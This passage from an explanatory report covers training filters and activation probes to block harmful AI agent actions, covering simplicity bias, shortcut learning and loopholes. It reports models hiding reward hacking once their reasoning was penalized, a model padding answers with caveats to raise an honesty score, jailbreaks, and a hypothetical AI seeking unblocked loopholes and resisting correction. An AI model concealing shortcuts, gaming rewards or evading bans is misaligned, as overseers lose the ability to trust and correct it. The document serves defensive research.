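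4. A learner that could quickly find a rule accurate enough to fit every example would therefore quickly solve the coloring problem.

The difficulty disappears if the learner is allowed to write its answer in another form. "(a and b) or (c and d)" is equivalent to "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". Any three-list rule can likewise be rewritten as a 3-CNF (conjunctive normal form) rule, which is a set of tests with up to three conditions each. An action must pass every test, and it passes a test by meeting at least one of that test's conditions. The learner can start with every possible test and cross out each one that a forbidden example fails. With 100 features there are about 1.3 million tests, which a computer can handle easily.

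But the learner may need more examples. There are at most 3^300 three-list rules over 100 features, so at ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 the finite-class bound is about 334,000 examples, compared with about 900 million for the 3-CNF class. Sharan and Wen note that if the true rule is known to be in the smaller class, using a richer class can help with computation but can never reduce the number of examples needed.

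Pitt and Valiant widen the hypothesis class and leave the set of forbidden actions unchanged, so their result is not an argument for S. Designers who replace C with S widen the set of forbidden actions, which lets them use a much smaller hypothesis class. They need fewer examples but get more false alarms.

One method combines the two kinds of widening. Pitt and Valiant describe it for applications where one kind of error would be catastrophic, and it works for rules like those in the ten-clause class, whose clauses have three conditions each. The learner starts with all 1.29 million possible clauses, which together block every action, and removes each clause that an allowed example meets. No allowed action meets a clause of the true rule, so the learner never removes those clauses. The filter therefore narrows towards C without ever missing a catastrophic action, and the learner needs no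 examples of catastrophe. However, the finite-class bound requires about 90 million examples to reduce false alarms to 1%, about the same as for S. A single catastrophic action wrongly labelled "allowed" could also make the learner remove a clause that C needs.

### From file records to activations

If a filter sees only the text of each command, it may have no exact rule for S. For example, a command to delete a folder called "build" is in S if the folder existed before the task, but not if the agent created it during the task. If 30% of these commands are in S, the filter must either block them all and be wrong 70% of the time, or miss some of the 30%. An exact rule is possible if the filter sees the whole session, but the rule has to track every copy, renaming and script. A record of which files the agent created reduces that tracking to one yes-or-no feature.

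No such record exists for "deceives the user", although the phrase is short in English. The category might already be present in a language model's activations, which designers can treat as a long list of features. A linear probe is a linear rule that researchers train on these activations without changing the model. If one direction in the activations separates deceptive answers from honest ones, the probe can detect "deceives the user" with a cutoff on a single number. If not, a probe needs a more complicated rule, or may fail.

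Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### Probes for high stakes and harm

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. This category is a kind of coarse superset, since it is much wider than catastrophe. The training conversations were synthetic, and the researchers removed those in which particular words gave away the answer. The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, including medical notes and mental health conversations. They performed comparably to medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the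 computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports similar savings in computation for Google's probes against misuse.

But at a false alarm rate of 1%, close to that of S in the file example, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. The probe also flagged a harmless question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

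Probes for harmful requests can do much worse on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other harmful collections. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate on the original collections, so the probes' high accuracy there did not show that they were detecting anything beyond wording.

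Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the altered requests. When the researchers reworded some of these requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing typical of the collections of harmful requests.

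### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe can also find a real category in the model that differs from the one the probe's designers wanted. Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so the same labels may fit both "harmful" and "the model will refuse". To tell the two apart in three small models, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

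At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

To test whether the model used these directions, Zhao and colleagues asked it whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

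A filter trained to predict refusals may fail when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) suppresses refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal even though the model's activations still represent the request as harmful, but that persuasive rewording sometimes makes the request look harmless in the activations too. They also found that the harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than the refusal directions do. The model may therefore represent harmfulness with several directions, so a probe trained on one kind of harm could miss another.

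### Probes for deception

Deception is hard to label because it depends on what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes. One probe, Did-You-Lie, reads the model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable models. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The median AUROC of the two probes fell from 0.91 and 0.87 to 0.75. With cutoffs fixed in advance, one probe was barely better than guessing.

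von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found some of the things that earlier probes track instead of lying. They had models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the false answers had all followed an instruction to play a character and the true ones had not, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instruction. When the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction, Did-You-Lie fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

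In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Every earlier probe but one had an AUROC below 0.4, so it tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception was a probe whose scores tended to be inverted. In the data used to train such probes, truthfulness usually coincides with following instructions, much as tank type coincides with weather in the parable of the Soviet tanks.

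Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on data that included questions where the model had been told to answer wrongly. Its AUROC was 0.976 when both answers followed the same character instruction. So truth seems to be close to a single direction in this model, at least for simple facts, but a learner may find another direction unless the training data rule it out. The researchers had to identify obedience as a problem before they could correct for it, and they expect other confusions remain.

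A probe can be accurate across topics and still rely on the wrong feature. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) transferred almost perfectly to the other two, but the lies shared a template, which the probe may have learned instead. *Position* (2026) reports that some deception probes often flag harmless sarcasm and recitation. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on neutrally worded data fail after trivial changes, but adding just four writing styles to the training data helps them generalize to unseen styles.

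### Larger probes and better questions

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better transfer with more varied data and larger probes. Their 163,016 transcripts came from 28 sources, and the lies were mostly statements that contradicted something earlier in the same transcript. They then tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. In one set of environments, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. The probes also worked well in Cooney and colleagues' setting, where earlier probes had done poorly, and distinguished a model lying about a hidden goal from another that truthfully gave the same denial.

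This is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that deception is simple in them. The most powerful of these probes is a small neural network that combines six layers and many tokens, so it chooses from a much larger hypothesis class than a linear probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also replaced "deception" with "knowing falsehood", a statement the model believes is false. This makes labelling easier but leaves out true but misleading statements. Designers who want a superset of deception would have to cover those separately.

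Designers can also change the representation without retraining the model. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction to classify the user's message, then read the activations at the end of that instruction. In one test on Gemma-4-12B, this raised a probe's AUROC for harmful inputs from unseen sources from 0.74 to 0.93. Asking the model to sort inputs into "A" and "B", without explaining either label, improved the ranking of inputs about as much as using the labels "malicious" and "benign". The gain was smaller on models whose probes already transferred well.

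### Whether capable models share human categories

Designers would have less to worry about if capable models came to represent the world as people do. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve, even with different architectures or training data. On this view, a category that is simple for people may also become simple for models. Cooney and colleagues' finding that lie detection improves with capability fits this view, but it covers only lies that prompts had requested.

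The evidence for convergence is mixed. Larger models can look more alike by chance, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this. After the correction, larger models still agreed more about which inputs are closest to one another, but most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that rival versions of the hypothesis can conflict because they use different criteria for similarity.

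Some of the similarity may also not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on one measure of overall similarity. Two models can also resemble each other without resembling people. According to the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), larger models should match human brain activity more closely if the hypothesis is correct and brains also share the same representation.

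Agreement about which inputs are close together could help a filter that compares each new action with known examples, but it doesn't guarantee that one cutoff along one direction separates all deception from all honesty. Even when a model represents the right category, the labels may fit another category equally well, as can happen with harmfulness and refusal. The filter's behavior then depends on which of the two categories the training method leads it to learn.

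## When a preference for simple rules makes a prohibition brittle

When two rules fit the same labels, neural networks tend to learn the one that is simpler in terms of the features they use. This tendency, called simplicity bias, can help a filter learn S, which designers choose partly because it is simple. But another simple rule may also fit the training data and let catastrophic actions through.

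### How an easy feature crowds out the others

Most neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on the training data. Several features may each separate the forbidden examples from the allowed ones.

1. At first the network is unsure about every example, so every example pushes it to rely more on every useful feature.
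2. The weights for the easiest feature grow fastest, because that feature is strong in the input or takes little computation to extract.
3. Soon that feature alone gives confident, correct answers, and the loss falls almost to zero.
4. The adjustments shrink as the loss falls, so the network almost stops learning the other features too.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in a case where common features slowed the learning of rarer ones.

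For example, suppose a filter adds up two weighted features. The first is 3 if a command contains the word "delete" and −3 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the command changes a file the agent did not create and −1 if it doesn't. In training, the two always have the same sign. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent keeps them in the ratio 3 to 1, so the first feature contributes nine times as much to the score as the second.

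With the usual logistic loss, an example's push on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its score in the correct direction. The push falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5, when the word "delete" supplies 4.5 of the 5 points. An overwrite that doesn't contain "delete" then scores −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, so the filter allows it, with an estimated 1.8% chance that it is forbidden. More training on the same data makes the filter more confident in this mistake, because the weights grow in the same ratio.

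*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the effect formally. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. It also describes a network trained to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the learned boundary did not use the vertical coordinate and passed very close to the points. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not restore the curve, but penalizing large outputs instead of large weights did, because it stopped the network from becoming so confident that learning faded.

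### The slab experiments

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed how extreme the preference can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Their main synthetic examples had 50 coordinates. A single cut on one coordinate separated the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, or "slabs", so separating them took four cuts. Any one coordinate was enough to classify every example correctly, but a network that used all of them would have had a much larger margin.

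Shah and colleagues scrambled some of the coordinates, substituting values from other examples, to find out which ones the networks used. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced the networks to guessing, but scrambling all 49 slab coordinates left their answers perfect and their confidence almost unchanged. The result was the same with 249 slab coordinates. The networks could learn slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple coordinate was removed from the data.

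A low threshold would not help a filter that behaved like this, because the filter could confidently allow an action even if 49 of its 50 features indicated that the action was forbidden.

The same thing happened with images. Each image in one class showed a handwritten 0 above a car, and each image in the other showed a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digits, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicle images.

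In another test, the simple coordinate could predict only 95% of labels, while each slab coordinate could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate. They classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly, presumably because they had memorized many of the exceptions, but only about 95% of new examples. Combining separately trained networks, or training on deliberately altered examples, did not make them use the slabs.

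Shah and colleagues designed these data to make simplicity easy to measure, so the competition between features may be less stark in real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the evidence came from partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They gave a definition and proved that the bias occurs in networks with one hidden layer.

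### How the training method changes the preference

Shah and colleagues found the bias with several training methods, but later work shows that its strength depends on the method. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues compared ordinary gradient descent with Adam, a popular method that enlarges the updates for weights with small gradients. On data with one easy and one harder feature, they proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary from the easy feature alone, while a simplified Adam uses both. On six benchmarks with misleading features, Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches of examples.

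Adam would not fix the two-feature filter, though. If every step changes both weights by the same amount, the word contributes 3 points for every point from the other feature, instead of 9. When the training examples score 5, an overwrite scores −2.5. The filter therefore assigns it an estimated 7.6% chance of being forbidden and still allows it.

Learning all the features at once can also hurt performance. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, a newer method that learns strong and weak features at about the same rate. Their training images showed a handwritten digit and one lit pixel whose position indicated the correct label. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned the digit first and did better than Muon on images without the pixel, but when it was bright, SGD favored the pixel and Muon did better.

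In another of their tasks, a network had to apply one simple rule across seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but it was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. In this case, simplicity bias helped the network trained with SGD learn the shared rule and handle the other 35. A network trained with a simplified version of Muon fitted the 14 just as well by memorizing them, but did poorly on the rest.

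The best degree of simplicity also depends on the kind of data. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the function that each unit of a network applies to its input, to test whether favoring more complex rules would improve accuracy. The usual functions were already close to the best for standard image classification. Functions that favored more complex rules did better on tables of data, probably because a small change in one entry can change the right answer. A log of yes-or-no features is much more like a table than a photograph, since one feature can decide whether an action is in S. Results from images may therefore be a poor guide to how simple the file agent's filter should be.

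### A one-word prohibition

Suppose the file agent's designers collect forbidden examples by searching incident reports for deleted files. Every forbidden command in the training data contains "delete", and no allowed one does. The rule "block anything that contains 'delete'" then classifies every training example correctly. The table shows what the rule might do in use. "Existing" files are again those the agent did not create.

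| What the filter sees | Actions per million | In S? | One-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes an existing file | 4,000 | Yes | Blocks |
| Overwrites an existing file | 6,000 | Yes | Allows |
| Harmless use of the word, such as the question "What does 'delete' do?" | 5,000 | No | Blocks |
| Everything else | 985,000 | No | Allows |

The rule raises 5,000 false alarms on actions outside S and misses 60% of S. It also misses 20% of C if one catastrophe in five is an overwrite.

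The overshoot of S would help if the learned boundary were slightly too tight around S, but it doesn't protect against these misses because the one-word rule leaves out all overwrites, however much data they destroy.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues coined the term "shortcut learning" in 2020 for this reliance on surface patterns, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). In one well-known example, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another partly by how many words they shared.

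Filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, have a similar problem. According to *InjecGuard* (2024), some of them learned to label text malicious simply because it contained words such as "ignore". In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues tested five filters on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. One filter rejected 53.9% of them, but only 23.8% after the researchers removed those words. For another, the rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so the words account for just part of its false alarms.

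A model can also learn position as a shortcut. Li and colleagues trained a model to resist injected instructions, then gave it two harmless questions in one prompt. In one test it refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, probably because attacks in its training data tended to come late in the prompt. These tests measured only false alarms, so they don't show how many attacks without the usual words or position would get through.

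Designers can look for such patterns before training. *UNMASK* (2026) found 61 surface patterns that correlated with the labels in a safety dataset whose responses were marked "chosen" or "rejected". Responses with apologetic wording were marked "chosen" 89% of the time. A model trained on these labels could do well by recognizing apologies without recognizing danger.

### When the simplest rule is the right one

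The same preference for simplicity seems to make S easy to learn and also make the learned rule fragile. The sample-complexity bounds are consistent with this, because they cover only actions from the same source as the training data, and the reports of deleted files contain no overwrites.

Simplicity bias helps when the simplest rule that fits the training data is the one the designers intended, and hurts otherwise. Designers can therefore make it helpful by choosing data that the wrong simple rules don't fit. If the 9,200 examples came from the agent's ordinary work, they would include about 55 overwrites labelled "forbidden" and about 46 harmless uses of "delete" labelled "allowed", all of which the one-word rule would get wrong.

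Even that may not be enough, because the learner will give up the one-word rule only if it fails often enough, and it would still be right on almost 99% of the examples. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with the unreliable coordinate, networks relied on a simple feature that was right only 95% of the time.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate how often. They propose that a network behaves roughly as if it were choosing the rule with the lowest value of

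(bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits per example to correct its predictions),

where N is the number of examples. A simple, inaccurate rule is cheaper when N is small, and a more complicated but more accurate one becomes cheaper as N grows.

Suppose the intended rule takes 50 more bits to describe than the one-word rule and is always right. If the one-word rule is wrong on 1% of examples, correcting its errors takes about 0.08 bits per example, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description after about 620 examples. If the one-word rule is wrong on 0.1%, this takes about 4,400 examples. If it is never wrong in training, the one-word rule gives the shorter description however much training data there is.

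More data can also be harmful. Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's color was a simple but unreliable clue. A watermark was a more accurate clue in training, but using it meant learning many patterns, and it would be useless in new settings. With few examples the networks relied on color, with more they relied on the digit's shape, and with more still they switched to the watermark. The training-set sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted. However, the theory treats each rule as using a separate feature, and real networks often blend several.

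A filter for C could go wrong the same way, by learning which customers happened to have backups during training. Choosing S removes this particular shortcut because backups don't affect S's labels.

### Examples that break the correlation

The most direct remedy is to add examples on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree. For S, designers can invent overwrites that don't contain "delete" and harmless commands that do, and a program can label them. In the two-feature filter, even one such overwrite would eventually be enough, because its loss stays high and training continues until the weight on the file feature is more than three times the weight on the word. A large network, however, might just memorize the exception.

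*CAPTURE* (2025) applies this idea to prompt injection. Its training data include 339 harmless prompts written to contain words that existing filters wrongly treat as signs of an attack. Li and colleagues likewise suggest training on harmless examples that look like attacks, but they don't know how this would affect the share of real attacks that filters catch.

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that adding counterexamples until the shortcut has no connection with the label can backfire. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to determine whether the sum of five numbers was odd. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd. This shortcut gave the wrong answer on every test example, and a run counted as a success if the network got all of them right at some point.

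| Training examples on which the shortcut was right | Successful runs with one layer | Successful runs with two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

(The one-layer networks had one attention head and the two-layer ones had two.)

Chou and Hoang's explanation uses the same process that causes gradient starvation. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no gradient. When the shortcut was right on 90% of examples, the average gradient from the counterexamples was roughly 9 to 17 times that from the examples that fit, which could cause a capable network to reorganize itself. The one-layer networks also received strong gradients from the counterexamples but kept using the shortcut. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the task is far simpler than judging an agent's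 actions.

With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer runs succeeded when the one-word shortcut was right on 90% of examples, but 15 of those 21 later returned almost entirely to the shortcut. A team that tests its filter only once during training could therefore miss such a reversal.

### Training several rules that disagree

Counterexamples help only if the designers suspect the right shortcut. They can instead train several rules that all fit the labels but disagree on other cases. Training separate networks in the usual way won't produce such rules, since the networks tend to find the same shortcut.

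Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give one network two or more output layers, called heads. Training rewards every head for fitting the labelled examples and penalizes statistical dependence between the heads' answers on unlabelled examples from the setting where the network will be used. The researchers then label a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most and keep the most accurate head.

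In one test, every waterbird in the training photographs was on water and every landbird was on land. The method reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two ordinary networks. On Shah and colleagues' images of digits and vehicles, it reached over 75% accuracy at recognizing the vehicles, while the other methods did no better than guessing. One label was enough to pick the better head for those images.

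Lee and colleagues keep only one head, but a cautious filter could block every action that any head forbids. Suppose one head learns "contains 'delete'" and the other learns S. The filter would block 15,000 actions per million, including all of S and the 5,000 harmless uses of the word. Designers could use this filter before they know which head is right. If labels later show that the word is irrelevant, they can drop that head and remove those false alarms.

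However, a strong penalty would push the heads away from these two rules, because the rules overlap more than they would by chance. S covers 1% of actions and the one-word rule blocks 0.9%, so if they were statistically independent, they would overlap on about 90 actions per million. They actually overlap on 4,000. Designers could avoid this problem by choosing unlabelled examples in which the four groups in the table are equally common, but they would already have to suspect the shortcut to choose them.

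Blocking the union is also guaranteed to stop the catastrophic actions only if one of the heads covers them. The consistent selective strategy checks every rule that fits the log, while a network with two heads checks only two. If 20 of the filter's 100 features fit the training data perfectly, both heads may learn wrong ones. With one head for each of those 20 features, the union would include S. But if each of the 19 wrong rules independently blocked 2% of harmless actions, together they would block about 32%. The designers would need labels for some of the disputed actions to eliminate the wrong rules.

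## How the learned region comes to differ from the intended one

A filter can block the wrong region because it relies on a shortcut, such as the word "delete". It can also do so because the training examples left out part of S, the training signal measured something other than the forbidden conduct, an agent searched for harmful actions just outside the boundary, or the concept behind S stopped fitting the world. A test on actions like those in the training log may reveal none of these problems, so designers need a different check for each.

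### Parts of S that the examples left out

Suppose a team trains a language model to keep injuries out of stories, as Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried to do, but nearly every injury in the examples comes from a sword or a knife. The model then classifies a shooting as "no injury". An alignment researcher who discussed this case offered three explanations:

1. The model has no concept of injury that includes a bullet wound, or doesn't know that shooting at people tends to hit them.
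2. The model knows that the shot will injure the character, but has learned that the designers care only about swords and knives.
3. The model knows that the designers would count the shooting as an injury, and lets it through anyway.

A model has a capability problem if it can't process information about bullets, and an alignment problem if it has learned what the designers want but doesn't act on it. A model that has learned that only blades count is harder to classify. The researcher suggested asking whether greater capability would make the problem better or worse, and expected it to help in this case, because a more capable model is better at inferring what people want and at asking for clarification when it is unsure. That is plausible for a large language model, but a small filter that turns a list of features into a verdict can't ask for clarification, so the designers have to find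 the gap themselves.

The team can start to tell the explanations apart by asking the model whether the character got hurt. If it answers "no", it doesn't understand the scene. If it answers "yes", the team can add shootings labelled "injury" to the training data, then test the model on burns and falls, which the data still lacks. A model that now blocks shootings but allows burns has only added guns to the list of things it blocks. The third explanation is the hardest to rule out, because a model that knows what the designers want can give the right answers whenever it recognizes a test.

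The file agent's designers can look for such holes before deployment by leaving one kind of file out of the training examples at a time. They train one filter without databases, another without photographs, and so on, and test each filter on the kind left out. If the filter trained without databases catches 99% of forbidden actions on other files but only 30% of those on databases, it has probably learned a list of file types instead of S. It will probably do just as badly on file types nobody thought of.

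Lengthening the log fills gaps in the examples only slowly. If one in 1,000 actions in S is of a particular kind, 500 examples of S have a 61% chance of including none of that kind. The designers can invent examples of a missing kind, but only after they notice it is missing.

### Training signals that measure something else

Even examples that cover all of S can teach the wrong rule if the reward or penalty depends on something other than membership in S. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) to a model's written reasoning.

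*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

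Google meant the penalty to discourage shortcuts, but the model learned to avoid writing about them instead. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have concluded that the training was working.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty on the reasoning is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them. The comparison covers only what the model wrote, so the 26% rise may have had another cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

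Google could detect the problem because it had a second measure, the solutions themselves, to compare with the reasoning. The file agent's designers could do the same. If they penalize the agent whenever its end-of-session summary mentions a deleted file, they should also record which files disappeared and check that actual deletions fall along with the mentions. The second measure stays useful only if nobody trains against it. Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, according to the safety report as quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of that report.

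Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic in February 2026. A reward meant to encourage honesty taught its model Mythos Preview to add more warnings and caveats, because these raised its score. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, and its review found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had dismissed some genuine alerts as false alarms, so a second measure also depends on people taking it seriously.

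This problem affects S less than a category such as "harmful", because S's labels come from file records. But an agent that loses reward for whatever the records show may learn to act through a service that the records don't cover.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

An agent that searches for high-scoring actions can find such gaps without further training. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. If action X scores highest and the designers forbid it, the next-best action is often a close neighbor that works in much the same way and falls just outside the ban.

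In Arbital's main example, programmers give an AI system the goal of making people happy, and it plans to administer heroin. They forbid heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They forbid every drug on the official list, and it plans to invent a new one. They then manage to forbid the system from forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so. After further bans, it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then advertising the drug. Eventually the system goes back to harmless errands and appears safe, until it becomes capable enough to resist correction and discovers that it can alter people's brains directly.

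Some of these bans were already broad, so the same problem could affect S as well as short lists of forbidden actions. Each ban appeared to work only because the system had not yet found the next option.

According to Arbital, we should expect this pattern when the system searches for anything that meets some criterion, the possible actions are too varied for the designers to know every action close to a forbidden one, and the designers can't state exactly what they value. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a ban on the center square is secure because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares is equivalent to the center.

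Whether a wider S removes the harmful neighbors depends on which actions S still permits. Suppose the file agent has to reduce a company's storage bill, and it always takes the permitted action that saves the most. The agent did not create the cache files in the table, and the provider erases a rented disk when a customer cancels the rental.

| Action | Monthly saving | Catastrophic? | In S? |
|---|---|---|---|
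| Delete the photo archive | $500 | Yes | Yes |
| Delete old cache files | $60 | No | Yes |
| Cancel the rented disk that holds laboratory records | $40 | Yes | No |
| Delete the agent's own temporary files | $5 | No | No |

If the designers protect only the photo archive, the agent deletes the cache files and nothing goes wrong. If they forbid all of S, it can't touch the cache files, so it cancels the disk and destroys the laboratory records. The wider rule makes the agent more dangerous because it blocks a harmless action that the agent preferred to the harmful one.

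More generally, let h be the highest score of any permitted harmless action and c the highest score of any permitted catastrophic one. An agent that searches perfectly causes a catastrophe whenever c is greater than h. Widening S can lower c, but it can also lower h by forbidding harmless actions. Widening S guarantees safety only if it leaves no catastrophic action permitted. If the designers extend S to cover rented disks, the agent deletes its own temporary files and saves $5.

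The designers could try to close every such route by defining S by the effects of actions, for instance as "any action after which data that the agent did not create is no longer available". That rule covers the canceled disk. But a filter would have to predict the effects of each action, including whether another copy exists, which is much of what made C hard to label. A rule about methods is easier to check but more likely to leave a neighboring action unblocked.

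Arbital therefore recommends conservative categories of approved actions, which would probably have stopped the agent from canceling the disk.

In a comment there, Christiano agreed that adding makeshift penalties to a maximizer looked doomed, but he doubted that sensible people would build such a system. He argued that any design with this problem would probably be unworkable for many other reasons. Yudkowsky replied that they might disagree about whether advanced systems will search a large space for the best option. A filter on top of an agent that earns reward for completing tasks seems fairly close to the design Christiano rejected, though a weak agent may not search hard enough for this to matter.

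Designers could also let a system infer the wider rule from a series of bans. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It breaks a blue one, then a red one, and they add a ban each time. A robot that learned what the bans had in common would stop breaking vases of any color. The post leaves open whether bans on vacuuming the cat and using bleach on paintings could even teach a system not to imprison small children.

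A commenter on the post points out that, as with simplicity bias, this helps only if the simpler rule is the intended one. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", but if people give rewards by pressing a button, "make people press the button" may be the simplest rule that fits all the data.

To find unblocked neighbors before the agent does, the designers can have a separate system list the highest-scoring actions that the filter permits, and have people examine the top of that list. They need to repeat this search whenever the agent gains a new tool or becomes more capable, because each change adds options. Another comment on the vase post mentions a real case of the problem recurring. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and several times, after rule changes blocked one strategy, it found another close to the blocked one.

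### When the concept behind S breaks down

An agent may find no loophole and still do something its designers never meant to permit, because in a new situation the words of the rule no longer refer to what they used to. The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this *model splintering*, which he defines in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* as what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending the old concept sensibly to the new situation.

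In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI system receives a reward for pictures with the word "happy" written on them. At first, every such picture shows a smiling person, and every picture marked "sad" shows someone who isn't smiling. The system then learns to change the text on the pictures it produces, so it can write "happy" across an unsmiling face. Until then, the face and the text had always agreed, so nobody had to decide which of them the reward was for.

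The same thing could happen to the file agent's rule. Suppose every file in training had a single author. "The agent created this file" and "nobody else has put work into this file" would then describe the same files. Later, the company moves to shared documents. The agent starts one at the beginning of a month-long task, and ten people write in it for weeks. S as worded lets the agent delete the document because the agent created it. The filter has learned S perfectly, so it allows the deletion, and more examples of single-author files would not change that.

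Here the designers have to decide something they had never needed to consider, whereas the designers of the model that ignored gunshots knew that a gunshot was an injury and had failed to include one. The answer is easy in this case, but other cases have no obvious answer. Armstrong notes that a car in a new color is clearly still a car, but that the old idea of temperature has two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

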